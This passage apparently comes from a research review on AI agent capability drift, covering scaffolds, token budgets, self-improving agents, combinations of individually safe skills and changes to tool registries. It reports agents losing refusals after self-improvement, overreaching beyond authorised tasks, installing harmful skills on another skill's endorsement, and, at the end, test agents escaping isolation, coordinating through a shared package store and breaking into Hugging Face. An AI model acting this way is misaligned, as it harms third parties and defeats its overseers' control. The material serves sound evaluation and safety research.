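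*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. Differences between tasks explained 32 per cent of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7 per cent, and differences between scaffolds 0.3 per cent. The scaffold mostly affected how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) the models used. Kimi K3 used about twice as many per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

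These results are hard to reconcile with the large gaps reported elsewhere. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), a position paper, cites Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged system differed by up to 6 points. Some of it comes from faulty connections between the scaffold and the benchmark. In another study they cite, one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a complete one, and the increase is better described as a repair than as a gain from the scaffold.

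Stronger models may also depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores in which GPT-4o ranges from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent across scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2 to 77.6. This is weak evidence because the survey mixes two versions of Opus. The pattern would fit the view of Goemans and colleagues that simple tools add less as models improve. These experiments don't test their prediction that elaborate scaffolds will add more, because none compared large multi-agent systems.

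The ARC-AGI-3 and software results may be compatible. A scaffold seems to matter a lot when it leaves out something the model needs, such as its own earlier reasoning, and much less once it provides the basics. All three of Liu and Han's scaffolds let the model read files, change them and see what happened.

Liu and Han's early runs are more informative about drift than the scores they report. The agents had web access in these runs, and in 71 per cent of trials the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off the network. This was right for measuring programming skill, but it removed the component that had most changed what the agents could obtain. Their finding that scaffolds hardly matter therefore applies to isolated systems, not to an office assistant that gains a web tool.

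### More computing power at the time of use

An operator can also let the same model work for longer by raising its token limit. This isn't capability drift by itself, but a baseline that omits the limit is incomplete. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of hacking task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. For the best current models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. Progress from one model to the next also looked about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit.

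Longer tasks need more tokens, so a tight token limit cuts them off first. AISI built a practice network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59 per cent when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, an increase that takes money but no particular skill. Another AISI account of its cyber tests reports that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same amount to the success rate, though the samples are too small to give precise rates.

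Larger token budgets help unevenly in other subjects. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a fuller paper from the same institute, tested budgets above those that evaluators usually allow. Scores rose by about 12 points on difficult mathematics and on a broad test of expert knowledge, but by only 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software benchmarks, and they barely changed on medical questions. The software gains were small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for those tests. The mathematics result is based on 12 problems and varied widely between models.

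Along with extra tokens, McFadyen and colleagues gave the model a scaffold that used compaction and let it submit many answers. In half the runs, the scaffold also told the model whether each answer was correct. On the test of expert knowledge, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. People doing real work rarely have a perfect way to check their answers, but a hacker can often see whether an attack has worked. A new tool that lets an agent check its results may therefore increase what the agent can do with a large token budget, even if the tool seems harmless.

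*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attacking and defending tasks by calculating how completed runs would have scored under lower budgets. Success on the attacking tasks rose with the budget. On a benchmark in which agents investigate security logs, more spending and more tool calls brought no meaningful improvement. The extra money often went to further searches after the agent had already missed the important field.

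A result from a practice network shows that a model can carry out a long attack there, but whether the same model could get into a particular company also depends on that company's defences and the attacker's access. For an operator, a test at 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence of what an agent can do when customers can run it at 50 million.

### Agents that write their own tools

Some systems extend themselves by repeating a loop. The agent attempts a task, records what it did, and receives feedback such as a score. It then writes a lesson to its memory, a new skill, or a change to its own code, which the scaffold loads at the next attempt. In some designs, the agent also uses its score to decide which version to keep and build on.

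ARC Prize observed part of this loop when it ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold with a closed environment for running code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way. It then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols, and another that checked its predictions against the game. In longer runs, it built small software libraries for a single game. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. It gives no matching run without the tools, so the results don't show how much they help.

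The preprint *Artifact-to-Capability* measures the effect of self-made additions more carefully, in a setting far from ordinary office work. Its experiments use Gomoku, a board game won by the first player to get five stones in a row. Three self-improving systems built on the same model played against simple programs, and the researchers then froze each system and tested it. One test used 1,756 fixed board positions for which a separate program had listed the acceptable moves. The other was 20 full games against the strongest opponent.

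One of the systems, DGM, is the agent mentioned earlier that rewrites its own strategy code. In the table, each row compares a version with the one above it, and version 4 is missing because it was a side branch:

| Version | Its own score | Positions gained | Positions lost | Games won out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | Not given | – | – | 20 |
| Version 3 | 347.0 | 522 | 139 | 19 |
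| Version 5 | 357.8 | 0 | 103 | 9 |
| Version 6 | 312.6 | 0 | 29 | 0 |
| Version 7 | 312.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score that guided the rewriting still rose at version 5 because its formula rewards long games as well as wins. In the researchers' tests, 11 of that version's 20 games reached the 200-move limit. The system then kept building on the weaker version.

The gain at version 3 is also less impressive than it looks, because that version handled a net 383 more positions than the starting program but won one game fewer. Version 1 handled more positions than any other version and lost all 20 games. Even in a game with simple rules, doing well on a fixed set of test positions evidently did not mean doing well in whole games.

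The study covers one game, one underlying model and one line of versions. After the researchers froze DGM, its code chose moves without calling the model. The results therefore describe programs that a model wrote, and may not apply to an agent that reconsiders its tools at every step.

### When additions lower performance

A second system in the study, Voyager, writes skills and a script that decides which skill to use. The finished system lost all 20 games. When the researchers removed one skill, which creates rows of three stones with both ends open, the system won all 20.

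The skill attacked well and brought Voyager into positions where both players could win on their next move. The script checked for the opponent's threats first, so Voyager blocked one of the opponent's two winning points instead of completing its own row, and the opponent won at the other. The 20 games followed only four different sequences of moves, which makes the sample smaller than it seems, but the cause is clear from the order of the checks in the script.

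The third system, Reflexion, stores written lessons. These helped it follow the rules but did not improve its choice of moves, so the rise in its overall pass rate can mislead. Without lessons, about half of its moves were illegal, mostly because it placed stones on occupied points. With them, it made more legal moves, and its overall pass rate on the fixed positions rose from 8.0 per cent to between 9.2 and 10.3. But the share of good moves among the legal ones fell from 16.0 per cent to between 11.6 and 14.5.

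*Artifact-to-Capability* also summarises several other 2026 preprints on harmful additions. Yan and colleagues found that when installed skills overlap, conflicts arise mainly when the system selects which one to read. Shang and colleagues found that an agent's success rate rises and then falls as its collection of skills grows. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory. The researchers then had a model repeatedly merge new lessons into its memory, and by the tenth round it solved only about ten of the 19, although they had supplied the correct solution at every step.

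An addition can also raise costs without lowering the score. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

### Refusals after self-improvement

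An agent that gets better at its job can also become less careful. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to undesirable or harmful results. Some of its experiments retrain the model and so fall outside capability drift, but the others change only the agent's memory, tools or workflow.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent worked through ordinary software tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests without the strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests that produced successful harmful code rose by less, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, so many of the requests it stopped refusing still produced nothing usable. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to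 66.9 per cent. The experiment compared strategies only with no strategies, so it can't establish whether the advice itself mattered or whether any long passage about coding would have had a similar effect.

Changing the workflow had a similar result. An automatic optimiser produced a seemingly innocuous design that makes three attempts at a task and picks the best. With this design, refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. In one example the researchers examined, the selection step picked a complete malicious program over a harmless simulation, apparently because the program was more detailed.

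The evidence on self-made tools is weaker. Shao and colleagues set 25 pairs of tasks in which an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where it might be dangerous. For example, a tool for unpacking archives might later be used on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Another model judged that an average of 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely across the eight models tested. (The paper's introduction gives over 76 per cent, but the results show 76.0 for the worst model alone.) In about half of the unsafe cases the tool was faulty, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. No agent did the second task without a saved tool, so the experiment can't show how much reuse added to the risk.

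Agents were also poor at vetting outside tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28 per cent of the time. Prompting it to check for safety first raised that to 69.0 per cent, but it still installed nearly a third of the malicious tools.

A loss of refusals counts as growth in reach if the assessors recorded refusals as a control, because the memory then lets users obtain something the assessment had ruled out. This is capability drift. If the assessors had instead tested the model with its refusals bypassed, they already knew it could write the code, and only its conduct has changed. The same paper describes a simulated customer service agent that became much more willing to give refunds after one unjustified refund earned it a high rating. Only its conduct changed, because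 it could already issue refunds.

### Whether reach only grows

Spera and Campbell both assume that adding a component never reduces what a system could do. Falling scores don't directly refute this, since a score measures only what a system did. The losing version of Voyager contained everything it needed to win, and swapping two checks in its script would have avoided the fatal block. DGM archives its old versions, so an operator could restore version 3 at any time. A lower score for the latest version is therefore no evidence that the danger from such a system has passed.

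But the assumption holds only if someone or something can leave the new component unused. A language model that chooses among tools can leave a bad one unused, though it won't always do so. Voyager's script consults its skills in a fixed order and cannot skip any. If nobody may edit the script, the extra skill took away the system's ability to beat that opponent. A closure calculated from the list of components would not show this loss.

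Overstating reach like this is sensible for leaks and attacks, since an assessor can reasonably assume that a dangerous combination works until someone shows otherwise. It is a mistake for safeguards, because a refusal or a check can stop working while the component that used to provide it is still installed, so the assessor has to test safeguards again after each addition.

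## Experiments on combinations of individually safe tools

Most scaffold experiments change many things at once, so they can't show whether two added parts do something together that neither does alone. To find out, researchers have to test the system with each part separately and with both together.

### The four-condition design

Suppose researchers want to know whether the office assistant's file tool and web tool are dangerous together. They run the same tasks with neither tool, with only the file tool, with only the web tool, and with both, and count the leaks each time. If the two tools' effects simply added up, the leak rate with both would equal the rate with neither plus the increase that each tool causes alone. The interaction is the amount by which the real rate exceeds that sum:

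interaction = both − first alone − second alone + neither

Xie, Du and colleagues applied this design to pairs of skills in their June 2026 preprint, *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*. In each pair, the first skill only finds things and the second acts on them. For example, the first might list the devices in a building and the second might switch devices off. The 150 pairs cover access permissions, reporting, device control, network settings and scheduled jobs. The researchers ran each pair five times per condition on nine models, with simulated files, services and devices.

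| Skills available | Harmful outcomes (average of nine models) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Finding skill only | 0% |
| Acting skill only | 1.4% |
| Both, with a neutral request | 33.6% |
| Both, with a request to use the two together | 35.9% |

With the neutral request, which described an ordinary task and did not tell the agent to link the skills, the interaction is 33.6 − 0 − 1.4 + 0, or about 32 percentage points. Telling the agent to link them added only 2.3 points, so the agents that would form the harmful chain when told to mostly formed it without being told.

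The zeros in the single-skill conditions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the low baselines follow largely from the scoring. A trial counted as harmful only if the finding skill discovered a target and the acting skill changed that same target. This sensibly excludes runs in which an agent used both skills for unrelated purposes, but a system that lacks one of the skills can hardly satisfy the rule. The interaction is therefore almost the same number as the rate with both skills. The single-skill conditions would have been a real test if the researchers had counted every harmful change, however it came about.

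### Differences between models

The average of 33.6 per cent describes none of the nine models well:

| Model | Acting skill only | Both, neutral request | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | −0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% | 3.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% | 24.2 |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% | 28.7 |
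| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% | 46.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% | 90.0 |

The two Claude models did no worse with both skills than with the acting skill alone. Without DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M2.7, the average would fall to about 19 per cent, so it depends heavily on the choice of models. GPT-5.5 completed the harmful chain about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4, so newer models aren't necessarily safer.

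A low rate could mean either that the agent refused or that it failed to link the skills. Refusal is the more likely explanation for the Claude models, which handle much harder tasks. A matched set of harmless chains would have settled the question, because a model that completes those but not the harmful ones is refusing.

### Endorsements and advice passed between skills

Xie and colleagues also tested whether one skill's output can lead an agent to trust something it would otherwise reject. Each of five models had 401 opportunities to install a harmful skill. On average, they installed it in 1.1 per cent of trials without an endorsement and in 83.9 per cent after a security-review skill endorsed it. Claude Opus 4.6 installed it in a quarter of the endorsed trials. Claude Opus 4.5 installed it in all of them, although it had never completed a harmful chain in the neutral pair test, so a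 model's caution in one kind of test evidently does not reliably predict its caution in another.

This second test is weaker evidence about combinations of individually safe tools. The skill being installed is harmful by itself, and a reviewer that approves it is faulty even if the reviewer's own actions look innocent. The result shows that agents rely too much on one another's approvals, which is a serious problem, but a competent inspection of either skill might have found the fault.

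In the third test, ten models had to approve or reject risky requests in 118 cases from areas such as finance, privacy and personnel. They approved 15.7 per cent when given unrelated background information, 27.0 per cent when given an ordinary description of the task, and 34.0 per cent after a skill gave strongly worded advice that did not amount to authorisation. The paper's abstract reports the rise from 15.7 to 27.0 per cent as a relative increase of 71.8 per cent; the absolute increase is 11.3 percentage points.

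Most of that rise occurred before any advisory skill was involved. The task description alone is the fairer baseline for measuring the effect of adding a skill, and even the strong advice added only 7 points to it across the full set. The researchers also tested a skill that reported plain findings, using 52 cases that met a stricter standard. In these cases, the models approved 35.1 per cent of risky requests with only the task description and 18.4 per cent with the plain findings. An advisory skill can therefore lower the risk as well as raise it, depending on its output.

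### How many pairs in a registry could be dangerous

Tests on hand-picked pairs of skills can show that dangerous combinations occur, but not how common they are. Xie and colleagues give a formula for how small risks accumulate. If a system has *N* possible paths from one skill to another, with an average risk *r* on each, the chance that at least one leads to harm is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. An agent with 20 skills has 380 ordered pairs. At a risk of one in a thousand per pair, that chance is 32 per cent, and with 40 skills it is 79 per cent. The paper presents the formula as a rough estimate and doesn't claim that failures are independent. The result depends on *r*, which can't be estimated from 150 pairs picked for their danger because it is an average over all pairs, including the harmless ones.

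In *When Safe Skills Collide*, another June preprint, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined 1,520 skills from a real registry, ClawHub, to see how often the failure that Spera proved possible could arise. Their framework, SkillReact, used a program to search each skill's instructions and code for fixed text patterns that suggest any of eight capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network or starting other programs. The program then compared those capabilities with ten forbidden capability patterns.

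The program flagged 869 skills, or 57 per cent, because they matched a forbidden pattern by themselves. The remaining 651 form 211,575 possible pairs, of which it flagged 47,075, or 22 per cent. A pair can match several patterns. For each pattern, the researchers audited 20 matches to see whether the risk was real:

| Forbidden pattern | Capabilities that must occur together | Pairs flagged | Real risks in 20 audited |
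|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | File reading, sending to the network | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Reading system settings, sending to the network | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access to credentials, sending to the network | 13,568 | 5 |
| "Lethal trifecta" | Credentials, file reading, sending to the network | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | System information, sending to the network | 2,968 | 3 |
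| Privilege escalation | Reading system settings, starting programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | File writing, starting programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Network, file writing, starting programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Credentials, network, starting programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Incoming network connections, starting programs | 56 | 1 |

When the audit is weighted by how often each pattern occurs, an estimated 18.2 per cent of the flagged matches are real risks (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3 to 27.4). If a pair's matches are either all real or all false, about 4 per cent of the possible pairs, or some 8,600, carry a real risk. Wang and colleagues treat the 22 per cent only as an upper limit on what their program can find.

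The labels are noisy. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabelled 50 of the skills, its agreement with the program was slightly better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.17. Phrases such as "no API keys needed" could trigger a match for what they rule out. Agreement was highest on the label for sending data to the network, with a kappa of 0.50, and removing that label eliminated 92 per cent of the flagged pairs. The raw count therefore shows little more than that many skills use the network and many others handle files or passwords.

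Two language models and one person audited the 200 matches. The models agreed on 159, but both rejected most matches, so they would often have agreed by chance. The published counts give a kappa of only about 0.34. The human auditor upheld all 159 agreements and judged 23 of the 41 disputed matches to be real. This person saw both models' verdicts before deciding, which may explain why they overturned none of the agreements. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a second auditor who doesn't see the models' answers.

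These are pairs that someone could install, but the study has no data on which skills users actually have together. The figures also leave out the 57 per cent of skills flagged individually. Someone who installed five skills at random from the full collection would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of those, so in many real collections a single skill may already match a forbidden pattern. But this depends on the same loose labels, and people don't choose skills at random.

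### The 39-out-of-39 result

Wang and colleagues then tested whether models would act on some of the flagged combinations. In 81 trials with abstract descriptions of the capabilities, three Claude models issued a forbidden command 17 times. In another 39 trials, they supplied the text of real skills and asked directly for dropper behaviour (downloading a program and running it). Claude Haiku 4.5 issued both commands in 36 of these trials and only the download command in the other three.

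This result does not show what share of risky pairs lead to harm. The 39 trials used 13 pairs, all of which included the same popular note-taking skill. The trials covered only one of the ten patterns, which accounts for under 2 per cent of the flagged pairs. The user asked outright for the harmful behaviour, and the researchers had turned off the usual permission checks. They recorded only which commands the model issued, not whether a program was fetched or ran. Haiku issued no forbidden commands in 24 trials with other skills and patterns.

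Responses to the same request varied by model. In nine trials per model on three of the pairs, Haiku always issued the whole chain and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused. Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight trials and refused in the ninth. Among six models from other companies, full compliance ranged from one of the nine trials to all nine.

The study's most useful experiment keeps the request fixed and changes only the skills. It used the six models from other companies, with three trials each:

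| Skills installed | Trials in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| Note-taking skill only | 12 of 18 |
| Partner skill only | 11 of 18 |
| Both | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |

Models complied most often when they had no skills. Wang and colleagues conclude that the request and the model's disposition explain compliance better than the pair of skills does.

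This control also shows how the interaction formula can mislead. The formula gives 11 − 12 − 11 + 17 = 5 trials out of 18, a positive interaction of about 28 percentage points. That is close to the figure for Xie and colleagues' chosen pairs, but here the two skills together did not increase the danger. The interaction is positive because each skill alone lowered compliance and adding the other lowered it little or no further. Anyone reporting an interaction should therefore report all four rates and check that the rate with both components is higher than the other three.

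### Agents that overreach unprompted

Unlike SkillReact, where users asked for something harmful, the preprint by Cao and colleagues uses ordinary requests. Its benchmark has 648 tasks in seven areas, including cloud administration, finance and personal errands. Each task can be completed by a permitted route, but also offers several tempting unauthorised steps. The four kinds of overreach concern data, tools, scope and time. Overreach in time covers saving information or scheduling follow-ups for a one-off job.

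In one task, a user asks for a scheduling poll for a planning meeting and for the winning time once four people have voted. Three calls to the polling service are enough. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the task and took three further steps, including sending calendar invitations and saving a summary. It then listed these steps as completed work and offered to post the result to the team's chat. It didn't hide anything, and apparently treated status notes in the polling service's replies as part of the task.

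Across 13 models, the share of runs with at least one unauthorised step ranged from 3 to 61 per cent. Here are five of them:

| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93% | 61% |

Collecting too much data was the most common kind of overreach for nearly every model. Overreach was usually avoidable, since 86 per cent of the tasks analysed were completed without overreach in at least one run.

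Models that completed more tasks also overreached more, with a correlation of 0.86, though this mostly reflects differences between model families. Once Cao and colleagues controlled for model family and task type, successful runs were about as likely to involve overreach as unsuccessful ones. Low overreach can also mean that the agent did little. A scaffold that separates planning from execution cut Qwen3.6-35B's overreach from 61 to 8 per cent, but its task completion also fell, from 93 to 24 per cent.

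The researchers call the benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often overreach happens in ordinary use. They ran each task four times on each of two probe models, and the automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of the eight runs overreached. Tasks that failed were sent back, and 88 per cent of the final set needed at least one revision. One of the probe models was Qwen3.6-35B, which later had the highest overreach rate, so selecting tasks this way may have raised its rate. A person checked 20 finished tasks and found that 12 met all five quality criteria.

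All the tools were present from the start, so the benchmark can't measure an interaction or any growth in reach. It is still relevant to drift because it suggests what agents may do with a tool added for another purpose. An agent that already searches mailboxes it doesn't need probably wouldn't ignore a new one.

### Combinations chosen by an adversary

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) combined whole models instead of skills in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, as in the hacking example described earlier. A strong model did the difficult but harmless work, and a weaker model that rarely refuses did the rest, which was easy but harmful. On 300 tasks that required writing code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for Claude alone and 2 per cent for Llama alone.

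Jones and colleagues also had each model work through the divided task alone, a comparison that the four-condition design lacks, to test whether the division itself helped. Llama's rate rose only to 3 per cent, so the gain came from using two models. That pair gave the most striking result of those they tried, though. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, had a rate of 25 per cent alone and 24 per cent with Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4 judged the results, and no security specialists checked them.

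Later experiments tested for leaks of private information instead of harmful code. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) splits information among several agents so that an adversary can infer a sensitive fact only by combining their answers. It gives the adversary a correct plan of questions, so the result is an approximate upper limit. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) has no adversary and tests agents one at a time, each using several tools. The agents' answers still revealed private conclusions, and instructing the agents to be careful helped only a little.

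*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) tracks the information passed between tools as well as the information in the final answer. It found that using tools well and protecting privacy are separate abilities, and that a score based only on the number of leaks can favor a model that calls fewer tools or fails the task. None of these privacy studies estimates how often such leaks happen to real users.

### The combination or the model

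Xie and colleagues express the risk of a path as the probability that the agent follows it, multiplied by the probability that following it leads to harm. With DeepSeek-V4 as the model, adding the finding skill to the acting skill raised harmful outcomes from 1.5 to 91.5 per cent. With both skills installed, replacing DeepSeek-V4 with Claude Opus 4.5 lowered them to zero. The harm depended on both the combination of skills and the model, so it makes little sense to call either one the true cause.

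SkillReact's control couldn't have shown an effect of access, so it isn't evidence that the risk comes from the model rather than from access. The six models in it received the text of the skills but had no tools to call. In the trials with Claude models, the agent always had a command line, which is enough to fetch and run a program, so the skills added no new ability. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the request was ordinary and the scored chain required both skills. The two studies are compatible. A pair of skills matters when it supplies something the agent lacks, and makes little difference when the agent already has the ability and the user asks for the harm directly.

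Agents can also act unsafely when the request is harmless and only one skill is involved. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless tasks along with single risky skills taken from public marketplaces. Across 15 set-ups, agents took an unsafe action in 17 to 53 per cent of cases. Some warned the user about the risk and went ahead anyway. Inspecting skills one at a time would prevent many of these failures, so it is still worth doing despite the evidence on combinations.

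In practice, a model's willingness is less stable for an operator than the list of components. It varied between two successive GPT versions, between a neutral chain and an endorsed installation, and, in the memory experiment by Shao and colleagues, with notes the agent had written for itself. *AgentCIScope* (2026), an October preprint that tested some of the newest models on 936 tasks, found that the surrounding software also matters. Claude Opus 5 leaked less private information in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-6 Astra leaked less in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's own agent software. Counting a leak in any of five runs, rather than in a single run, raised the rates by 4 to 19 points, so one clean run is weak evidence that an agent will keep refusing.

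## Evidence from deployed systems and incidents

Operators and users choose which tools a deployed agent gets, whereas researchers make that choice in an experiment, and publishers keep changing the tools after release. Researchers have counted the available tools and tracked some of the changes, and AI companies have described a few cases in which their agents did serious damage. Hardly anyone has recorded what a deployed system could do before and after it gained a component.

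### How many published tools can act

The largest count is the one mentioned earlier, of 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, had a language model sort these tools by whether they read information, analyse it or change something outside the model, and estimated how often people download each kind:

| Kind of tool | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
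|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Searching the internet | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent. Much of the rise came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools like these make up 14 per cent of published tools but 45 per cent of downloads, and one of them can expand what a system can do more than a dozen narrow tools can. For example, an office assistant that can operate a browser can use any website where it has an account. The number of servers that can make payments also grew, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

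The download figures cover only about a fifth of the servers and count installations, not calls. Stein warns that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Each installation counts once for every tool on the server, so a server with thirty action tools has thirty times the weight of an equally popular server with one. Stein also recorded each server's tools on a single date, so the trend can show people moving to servers with more action tools but not existing servers gaining them.

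The distinction between reading and acting is also only a rough guide to danger. Internet search counts as reading, but it sends a query outside the company, and an assistant could include a line from a confidential contract in that query. The risk depends on what else the assistant can open. From a count of separate tools, an assessor can learn what operators could add, but not which tools they have connected to each other.

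Agents increasingly help write the tools. Among new servers, the share with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. A programmer who uses a coding assistant still decides what to build, so this is not evidence that agents extend themselves, but it does mean that programmers' time limits the supply of tools less than it used to. Stein adds that monitoring public tools will stop working if agents start building their own as needed.

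There is less evidence about how freely operators let agents use their tools. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners in which 68 per cent of those deploying agents restricted their autonomy, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Such a limit gives people more chances to notice a mistake, but it does little to limit an agent's reach, since the office assistant's contract leak takes only two steps.

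### How often published tools change

Two studies have followed changes in the official MCP registry, a public list where applications look up servers by name. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) analysed all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6 per cent, at least one change was "silent", meaning the server kept its identifiers while its description or destination changed.

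These figures are less alarming than they sound. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a new description, which the registry limits to 100 characters, and a new description does not necessarily mean a new capability. The figures also exclude servers with only one version, which can't have changed between versions. If those are included, about 21 per cent of all servers in the registry had changed.

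*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found similar results by tracking the same registry for 89 days up to late July. Three-quarters of the servers observed often enough to assess never changed, and the most active 5 per cent produced 61 per cent of all changes. Within any 30 days, about 12 per cent of the entries present at the start changed in some way. Both studies are preprints, and Bharti has corrected five claims from his first version. Together, they suggest that an operator with a handful of servers may see no changes for months, while another who relies on one very active server sees them every week.

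A rarer but more serious change is when a server moves to a different host while keeping its name. Kraishan found that 370 servers had done this, or 4.2 per cent of those with several versions. An application that already uses such a server is not notified of the move. Kraishan assumes that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. After a move, the agent may be able to do exactly what it did before, but someone else may receive whatever it sends.

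Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious warning from Kraishan's security scanner. The scanner was right in only 56 per cent of the cases Kraishan checked by hand. The link is a correlation, and Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance explains both the silent changes and the warnings.

Neither study could detect a new tool, because the registry doesn't store tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from the version histories of 515 servers, does list added tools among the common kinds of change. The best numbers come from *SchemaCaps* (2026), a paper by Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee accepted for a 2027 conference. They installed 604 releases of 39 server packages, published between January 2025 and September 2026, and retrieved the list of tools from each release.

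Across successive releases, the servers added 907 tools and changed the inputs that existing tools accept 1,197 times. Of these changes, 580 were backward compatible, meaning every old call still worked. But 412 of the compatible changes let an agent supply a value that the earlier version didn't allow. Most of these were probably harmless, such as a new way to limit the number of search results. The researchers judged that at least 76 were more important because they affected what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

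A server called Desktop Commander had a tool that accepted a command and a time limit. In the next release, the tool also accepted the name of a shell, the program that interprets the command. This may add little to what an agent could do, because an agent that can run any command can usually start another shell. But if an operator had blocked dangerous commands with a filter written for the old shell, some of them might now get through. Whether the update causes drift therefore depends on the controls around the tool, which can't be determined from the release alone.

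Ameur and colleagues also checked whether software detects such changes in eight products, running four and reading the code or documentation of the others. The results were clear for six, none of which asks the user to approve a tool again when its inputs widen. The code editor VS Code, for example, ties approval to the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the update. One developer kit can report changed tools, but only if a programmer turns the check on.

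The 76 important changes don't give a rate for MCP servers in general, because the researchers chose official and popular packages. The official ones had no such changes, and two packages accounted for 62 of the 84 changes flagged by an automatic first pass. The study shows that approved tools gain abilities and that common software accepts these changes without alerting anyone. To learn how often this expands what a real system can do, researchers would need to know which servers its operator had connected, and when.

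### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' full abilities.

OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, each in an isolated environment. Many of them could install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's research network, and they shared a login to it. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. They didn't need a security flaw to do this, but by 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, partly with information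 from the board.

In late June, agents took administrator control of the store. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to the test but let the test continue. When the store failed on 4 July, they took it offline, removed the shared login from new work and blocked the routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages, and on 9 July one agent reached the internet through a different flaw in the store. Agents then found login details that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. The agents used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to enter its production network between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the break-in to its agents a week later.

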